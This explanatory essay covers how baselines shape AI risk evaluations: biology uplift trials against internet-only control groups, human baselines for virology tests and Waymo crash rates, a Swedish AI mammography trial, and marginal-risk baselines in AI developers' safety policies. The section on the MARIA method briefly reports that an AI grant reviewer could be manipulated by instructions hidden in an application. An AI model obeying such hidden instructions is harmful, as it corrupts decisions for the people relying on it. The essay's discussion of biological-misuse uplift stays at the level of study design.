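Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so one early advantage can carry through the whole sequence. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

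The result surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. In an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also values the trial for measuring what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

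### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The P-value of 0.759 means that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four. This is a good reason not to claim an uplift, but it does not show that the uplift is zero.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

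So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and probably did not triple their success. The evidence is too weak to conclude either that AI gives no uplift in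 the laboratory or that it gives a 1.4-fold uplift.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of sorting results into significant and not significant. It also sets a stricter threshold than usual, P < 0.005, for new causal claims. The lower threshold protects against false alarms but makes small trials even less able to detect a real danger.

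A much smaller pilot illustrates the problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

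After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The control group's total is unclear because the text describes one additional success, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

Romero-Severson and colleagues interpret the control group's success differently. If most people can do a task without AI, AI has little room to improve their results, and the trial will show no uplift even if AI would help with a harder task. The Los Alamos staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups further. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, because its full sequence was so hard that almost nobody finished it with or without AI.

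### The same baseline with a different task

Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the research group SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each, with either AI or the internet alone.

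Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high.

For four of the sets, Zhang and colleagues had a second baseline, the scores of experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat these experts on three of the four. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, and the experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The uplift from AI is the gap between the novices' two scores, not their lead over the experts.

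The exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise, on which the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. The exercise had other faults, including a missing section in the participants' instructions, so it is only weak evidence that a control group with one well-chosen document can be much harder to beat than one with a search engine.

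With these results in hand, we can compare the trials. Every one of them used an internet-only control group.

| Trial | AI | Task | With AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Models of summer 2023 | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Acquisition plans | Scores 2.53 times as high |
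| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | Several, mid-2025 | Laboratory | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several, mostly mid-2025 | Computer-based problems | About 17% against 5% |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* | Unreleased Amazon model | Attack plans | Material uplift in one of four domains |

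The trials by Hong and by Zhang are the most informative pair. Both gave people several leading models of about the same date and blocked AI summaries in the control group's search results, so the task is the most likely reason for the different results. A language model can answer a written question, but a novice still has to carry out its advice by hand, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants and scoring also differed, so the task may not be the whole explanation.

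The effect of model date is harder to isolate. Planning trials went from no detectable difference with 2023 models to a large difference with Opus 4, as we would expect if better models help more. But the companies used different participants, tasks and grading. A clean test would repeat one trial's design with a newer model. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and reports that companies launched four new leading models while the Active Site trial was running. That trial's results describe models that are now more than a year old.

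The results also depend on how skilled people are with AI. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot what had gone wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI averaged 25%. Practice might close part of that gap, but people who used AI more in the Active Site trial did not do better at cell culture.

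How much training participants should get depends on the purpose of the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews with people who run these trials. Most of them thought participants should be trained or experienced AI users if the aim is to find the most a model could contribute. Participants with ordinary AI skills are a better choice for estimating what an ordinary novice would achieve today. The standard suggests training both groups, as Active Site did, because training only the AI group could accidentally teach it some biology.

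### What the control group really had

Many search engines now place an AI-written answer above the results, so an "internet only" control group may still have access to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists this among the problems of uplift trials, along with participants who consult chatbots after hours.

AI use in the control group usually makes the measured uplift too small. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20%, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate will then be 12%, and the researchers will report an uplift of 8 percentage points instead of 10. The measured uplift also shrinks when people in the AI group don't use their AI.

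Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Others may have lied, but cheating would have to be far more common to hide a large effect. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged all AI use on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most people doing the written tests had little reason to cheat, because they were on site and paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. Being paid this way also gave them little reason to try as hard as a determined attacker would.

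Whether to block AI summaries depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Blocking them approximates a pre-AI baseline, which suits the question of how much AI as a whole has added. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" as an example. A company that wants to know what its next model will add needs a post-AI baseline, so its control group should be free to use existing models. The same model could show a large uplift over the pre-AI baseline and almost none over the post-AI one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and found that shifting baselines were a recurring difficulty.

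An internet-only group can also be worse off than a real attacker. Active Site's control group could read online textbooks and discussion forums but could not post a question, send an email or ask anyone for help. A real novice could take a course or find a mentor under a false pretext. If a mentor can teach what a chatbot teaches, a trial without mentors overstates what AI adds for anyone who could find one. But a mentor might get suspicious, so an attacker may have good reason to prefer a chatbot. One solution is to give both groups every realistic source of help and let only one of them use AI. The difference between the groups would then measure what AI adds to the help a real attacker could get.

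### Novices or experts?

Most of these trials recruited novices, and some biosecurity researchers think this is the wrong group to watch. Trained people know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner. By the time a complete beginner can finish a difficult workflow with AI, people with partial training may have been getting dangerous help for years. Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

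A small uplift to the general public could add more risk than a large uplift to experts, because the public is so much larger. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if able to. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the some 200,000 with biology PhDs. The calculation assumes that malice is equally common in both groups and that novices can succeed at all. The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt the second assumption for mid-2025 models.

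I think it is better to test both novices and experts than to replace one group with the other, since novice trials indicate how many people might become capable and expert trials could give an earlier warning. The evidence on who gains more is thin. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained more than students, but neither gain was distinguishable from chance. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and suggests that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These people are easy to overlook in a trial that sorts everyone into novices and experts.

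Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are scarcer and differ more from each other, so random groups of ten or twenty may be badly matched. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a comparable task without it, in random order, and comparing the two results. Researchers also need a way to score original work, which may have no known right answer.

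### From a trial result to a change in risk

A trial measures success at a task, but a government or company wants to know how much harm to expect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* connects the two by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Experts estimate all four twice, first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers with a model of a given ability.

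To test whether experts would check the baseline figures carefully, the method's developers sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with many past incidents. Biological attacks are so rare that their baseline depends much more on judgement.

Suppose that, without AI, 50 groups of computer criminals each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $16 million. But if AI also attracts 10 more groups and lets every group make 6 attempts a year, the damage is nearly $29 million. An uplift trial would help estimate only the success rate, so an analyst who relied on it alone would miss more than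 half of the increase.

To apply a trial result to the real world, an analyst must also choose whether to carry over the ratio between the two groups' success rates or the difference. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 15% in a trial, and real attackers without AI succeed 0.1% of the time because they face obstacles that the trial left out. Tripling the real rate gives 0.3%, while adding 10 percentage points gives 10.1%, more than thirty times as high. The trial cannot settle which assumption is right, because that depends on whether the skill it tested was the main thing holding real attackers back.

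This matters when people use trial results to estimate risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites work by Righetti that starts with a hypothetical uplift of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. The 10 points apply to what people are able to do, so the calculation also needs separate estimates of how many of them would try and what else could stop them.

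The baseline in the risk model must also match the trial's control group. Some attackers in 2025 were already using chatbots, so a baseline estimated from that year's attacks includes some of AI's contribution. Multiplying that baseline by an uplift measured against a control group without AI would count that contribution twice.

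## Human performance as the baseline

The biology trials measured how much people gain from using AI. Other studies give an AI system and a group of people the same task and compare the results. The human baseline in these studies is how particular people performed under particular conditions, and the phrase "compared with humans" usually leaves out who the people were and what the conditions were.

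### Which people, and under what conditions

Recent AI tests compare models with very different groups of people, so a model could easily outperform the group used in one test but not the group used in another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with disease-causing microbes, uses the median score of expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses the best attempt at each task by specialists recruited from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

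A baseline that uses the best human attempt also depends on how many people try. If each specialist has a 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one of two will solve it 51% of the time, and at least one of five will 83% of the time. A fair comparison would give the AI the same number of attempts.

*TasteVal* sets the conditions for its human baseline unusually carefully. It pays its specialists to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they start, then gives them the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the AI systems. The specialists may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule is suitable for testing whether AI has better judgement than unaided people. A laboratory whose researchers already consult AI all day would need a baseline that allowed it.

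*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks companies to report at least how much time their human participants had and what resources they could use. It warns that people who lack time, tools or incentives will score too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. When the task is driving or diagnosis, a weak human baseline instead makes the AI look safer than it is.

*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable claims that models outperform people. It recommends practices for designing, running and reporting a baseline, and provides a checklist.

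### What it means to outscore virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Götting and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, had virologists answer questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the virologists.

This baseline is demanding because few virologists could match specialists across so many subfields. It would have been more demanding if the experts, who had to answer quickly, could have spent a day on a problem or asked a colleague.

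The 94% is also a rank, so it does not show how large the gap was. Suppose experts average 22% and a model scores 44%. The model has done twice as well as the experts but still got more than half of the questions wrong. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that o3 did twice as well as virologists on the text-only questions. It also uses a third measure, which divides the model's lead by the difference between the experts' score and a perfect score. In the example above, the result is 28%.

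Newer models have made the human comparison less informative. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a score of 31% beats the median expert, and every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48% and 61%. When every model beats the human baseline, the comparison no longer helps identify which model is more dangerous.

A high score also does not show that a model could help someone cause an outbreak. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the Beam report describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Someone who asks a model for help still has to do the laboratory work. In the Active Site trial, models from the same year as o3 gave novices no detectable advantage in completing the core tasks.

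The score rules out the argument that a model is harmless because it knows too little to advise anyone. How much the model's advice adds depends on who receives it and who else they could have asked, so measuring it requires an uplift trial.

### Driverless cars: one fleet, several human benchmarks

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest public record of an AI system doing a dangerous everyday job. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

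The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a smaller figure. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a crash. During those years, federal rules required driverless car companies to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and kept the ones that a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 of the 372 crashes that Waymo's cars had while operating on public roads with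 no human driver.

The table shows how much such choices matter. The first row is the IIHS result. The second and third rows compare the same Waymo rate with 2022 national figures that Waymo cites. The last row keeps the IIHS benchmark but counts every crash Waymo reported.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human benchmark | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
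| Police-reportable | Vehicles in police-reported crashes, same cities, no freeways | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Police-reportable | Vehicles in police-reported crashes, whole country | 1.28 | 3.3 | −61% |
| Police-reportable | Police-reported crashes, whole country | 1.28 | 1.9 | −33% |
| All reported | Vehicles in police-reported crashes, same cities, no freeways | 7.45 | 4.06 | +83% |

The last row reverses the finding because it compares every scrape Waymo reported with only the more serious human crashes. The third row makes a subtler mistake by counting human crashes rather than the vehicles in them. When two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Waymo's record counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the human figure should also count each vehicle involved.

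Published comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers have had these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 1.67 incidents per million miles for driverless cars with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, and called the rates comparable. It also warned that its incidents included near misses and came from several states, while its mileage came only from California. A 2018 estimate, which *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites, put self-driving cars' performance at 15 to 4,000 times worse than people's. It relied on 42 crashes in California, where companies had to report crashes however small the damage.

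#### How far to trust the filter

The IIHS result depends on judgements about which crashes a reasonable person would report. To check those judgements, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They took this as evidence that their method, if anything, overcounted driverless cars' reportable crashes. But those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes across all companies, more than the 159 they had classed as reportable or "maybe". Raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would shrink its advantage from 68% to about 64%.

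Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written rule to the same kind of incident descriptions. On a set of crashes matching the IIHS sample, the model classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If that excess applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, Waymo's advantage would be about 61%.

Jang also found that the descriptions, which the companies write, do not always mention the police. In 237 of 512 crashes for which the federal data named a police agency, the description did not mention the police and the model classed the crash as not reportable. Even with a better rule, researchers who rely on the descriptions alone will therefore miss some crashes that belong in the comparison.

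#### Missing human crashes and easier streets

Waymo adds unreported human crashes to its benchmark, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. With that correction, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. The correction is reasonable, but the estimate is national and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the reductions it reports for those outcomes don't depend on this estimate.

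Location has a larger effect. Waymo advises against using a national average and gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27, but it also covers Oakland and other surrounding cities and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's correction for those crashes explains only part of this fivefold gap.

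Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The second comparison is deliberately harsh, because it mixes different periods and definitions of an injury crash. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore much more secure than any estimate of how much lower it is.

#### Average drivers, careful drivers and taxi drivers

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, looking at their phones or driving aggressively. It is an appropriate baseline for measuring how Waymo changes road safety today, provided its passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers. Someone who always drives sober and attentively would want a comparison with drivers like herself.

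In some of its other safety research, Waymo uses a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers from public data, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

Suppose that people drive a tenth of all miles while impaired, distracted or aggressive. For careful drivers to match Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles over the rest, crashes would have to be about 23 times as frequent in that tenth, which would account for about 72% of all crashes. Careful drivers also get hit by other people. Waymo therefore probably has a lower crash rate than careful drivers too, but by less than 68%.

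Limiting the baseline to newer human-driven cars changes the result only slightly. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

A robotaxi most directly replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. It found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than those drivers, while those of Cruise, a rival that later stopped its driverless service, crashed considerably more often. These results don't support a general claim that driverless cars are safer than people, even within one city.

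#### Empty cars and rare deaths

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Whether to adjust for it depends on the decision being made. A passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied car. For a city, having fewer people exposed to injury is a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, unless the empty cars add traffic. Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less common than with human drivers.

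Neither source yet provides much evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but at the human rate they would have had only about one in 50 million miles. Waymo still doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison.

Another objection comes from the insurance trade association NAMIC, which wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price driverless miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A car that crashes less often could still be costly to insure if it carries expensive sensors.

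### When the human error rate is unknown

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI read the scans of one group, and two radiologists without AI read those of the other. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising screening, rather than AI alone with a radiologist. A trial for clinics where one radiologist normally reads each scan would need a different control group.

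Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include tumours that the readers missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, so AI would have been useful even if it had only matched the accuracy of screening without it.

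Many human processes are never checked against outcomes. Officials who score grant applications, for example, rarely learn how the rejected projects would have turned out. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for these cases that accepts the existing process as tolerably safe and estimates only the marginal risk of replacing it.

Evaluators cannot observe the risk of either process directly, so they use substitutes. Some substitutes measure predictability, such as whether a system gives the same score when it sees an application again or reads a paraphrase of it. Others measure capability, including agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. A third kind uses games in which two systems try to persuade each other or predict each other's next move. One system ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every chosen dimension and better on at least one.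 If neither ranks above the other, evaluators record that they cannot rank them.

Chen and colleagues applied the first two groups of measures to a process in which two people score each application from 1 to 5 and a third steps in if their totals differ too much. An AI reviewer would replace one of the first two. Its scores were stable over ten repetitions, but it agreed with human reviewers less than the humans agreed with each other. It also shifted results slightly towards large vendors and introduced a new vulnerability, since an applicant could hide instructions to the AI in a document.

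These findings show a team where to look, but not which process makes better decisions. The games don't show that either, because a persuasive system can win an argument while being wrong. The method also works only if AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, so the team would have to test the hidden-instruction problem separately.

MARIA's most useful advice may be to reserve expensive expert checks for important cases in which the human and the AI disagree. For yes-or-no decisions, checking every disagreement is enough to show which makes fewer errors. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 applications, and experts find that the AI was right on 60 and the human on 40. The AI has made 20 fewer errors. Errors they share don't affect this difference, so experts don't need to check the other 900 cases to calculate it. But the human and the AI could both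 be wrong on 5 of those cases or on 300. Checking a random sample of them would show whether the process already accepted as safe is in fact safe.

### Is "better than humans" enough?

There is a strong argument for using a system as soon as it performs better than the people it would replace. Waymo cites a modelling study by the research organisation RAND, in which introducing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Anyone who wants to wait for nearly perfect cars has to account for the people whom human drivers would injure in the meantime.

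Average error rates still don't show how often two readers miss the same tumour. If two radiologists each miss 20% of tumours and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same tumour only 4% of the time. Two copies of a model that misses 15% would each do better than either radiologist, but if both copies miss the same tumours, the pair still misses 15%. Real radiologists also tend to struggle with the same difficult scans, so the gap would be smaller in practice. A hospital should measure how often the new arrangement as a whole fails, as the Swedish trial did, instead of comparing one reader with one model.

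Errors can also cluster in time. A tired driver endangers the people around one car, while a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet on the same day. If a thousand cars stalled in the same hour, they could block ambulances across a city, unlike a thousand breakdowns spread over a year. Waymo combines data from different software versions when it calculates crash rates, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. This is a sensible way to measure past effects, but it provides weaker evidence about the next update. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

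A lower total can also come with higher risk for some people. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on only three crashes (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 3.69). Waymo's longer record is reassuring, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. If the early figure had held up, cyclists could fairly have objected to a technology that made the roads safer on average.

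A system that makes errors less often than humans can still cause more total harm if people use it much more. A driverless trip that replaces no human driving adds some risk however small the increase in traffic, so Waymo is wrong to argue that its service could increase the number of crashes only by raising total traffic by more than 80%. At an 82% lower injury-crash rate, a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of a human-driven one. The service therefore reduces injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles replace human driving, or more than about 26% without the correction for unreported crashes. Trips that people would otherwise have made on foot or by train, and miles that empty cars drive between passengers, do not count toward that share.

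## Earlier years, earlier models and competitors' models as the baseline

Several of the largest AI developers now decide whether to release a new model and how strongly to safeguard it based partly on marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond a baseline. That baseline is often other AI, such as the best models of an earlier year or a competitor's latest release.

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in 2024 during a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer can't recall an open model, and users can strip out its safeguards, so some people wanted governments to restrict such releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the case for restriction depended on how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology, such as web search.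 Under its framework, an analyst names a threat, works out how serious it already is and what defences exist, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The paper concluded that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it did not conclude that open models were safe.

When companies began applying the same idea to their own releases, many capable models were already available, so "existing technology" became ambiguous. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they meant a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. Chen and Alaga worry mainly about post-AI baselines, because these move with each release and every model can look safe by comparison while the total risk grows.

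### Ten releases, each a little riskier

Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10% over the previous model. If the risk starts at 100, the first release raises it to 110 and the second to 121.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Risk (original = 100) | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 5th | 10% | 161 | 61% |
| 8th | 10% | 214 | 114% |
| 10th | 10% | 259 | 159% |

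If each release raises risk by 10% over the previous one, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original (1.1 to the tenth power), although no developer has reported an increase of more than 10%. The absolute increases also grow, from 10% of the original risk at the first release to about 24% at the tenth. If every company had promised extra safeguards for any model that raised risk by half, the fifth release would have required them when compared with the original model, but no release would have required them when compared with the one before it.

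Real evaluations would probably miss steps of this size, since even the Active Site trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Ten companies could each run an honest trial of that size against the previous model and find no significant difference, while the risk more than doubled overall.

The growth rate is an assumption. If each release added 10% of the original risk instead of 10% of the current risk, the total after ten releases would be 200. The total could also fall if defences improved or companies withdrew older models, although nobody can withdraw an open model. A company that compares its model only with the previous one can't tell which of these is happening.

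A fixed baseline such as 2021 is little help to a company deciding whether to release a model, because holding the model back would not restore the conditions of 2021. Once every new model far exceeds what people could do in 2021, the comparison also no longer shows which models are more dangerous. But a developer that uses only a moving baseline can correctly find that each release adds little risk and still miss the danger that builds up over many releases.

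Chen and Alaga recommend that companies state which kind of baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask companies to abandon moving baselines.

### What the companies' policies compare with

Most large developers have published policies on how they will handle the most severe risks. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen such policies in October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

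The table lists some of the baselines in those six companies' policies. The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the Anthropic row from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other four rows give the wording that Williams and colleagues quoted.

| Company | Date of policy | Compared with | Fixed or moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
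| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Moving |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | Probably moving |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Moving |

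These documents change often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone quoting a policy should check its date.

OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is a model that lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as one example of what "otherwise" could mean.

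The two dates fall on either side of ChatGPT's launch, so Anthropic's baseline already includes GPT-4. This may matter little for biology, since OpenAI's trial found only small gains from GPT-4. It could matter much more for programming, which GPT-4 already did fairly well.

Meta's wording is the most permissive of the six. Its policy sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model is over the critical threshold only if the scenario would not happen without it. On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would cross that threshold. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

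Amazon's phrase is harder to classify. Internet search sounds like a baseline without AI, but search engines now show AI-generated answers, and "existing tools" could include other companies' chatbots. Microsoft avoids this ambiguity by naming open-weight models.

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline in the same document. It decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a 2021 baseline, but it can consider competitors' models when deciding how strongly to guard its own. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share evidence that they are. A model far above the danger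 threshold by the 2021 standard could therefore still get weaker protection because a competitor released a similar model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI also considers competitors' models in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The conditions about giving public notice and keeping stronger safeguards than the rival apply only when OpenAI explicitly lowers its requirements.

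The framework is due for replacement or revision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework but did not discuss the marginal-risk rule. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a new framework for structured arguments about the risk of continuing a training run.

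### Faster than before, or faster than without AI?

An earlier period can be a very different baseline from a world without AI, even when the subject is AI research. Both companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. For OpenAI, one sign of the critical level is that a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

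Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. It compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

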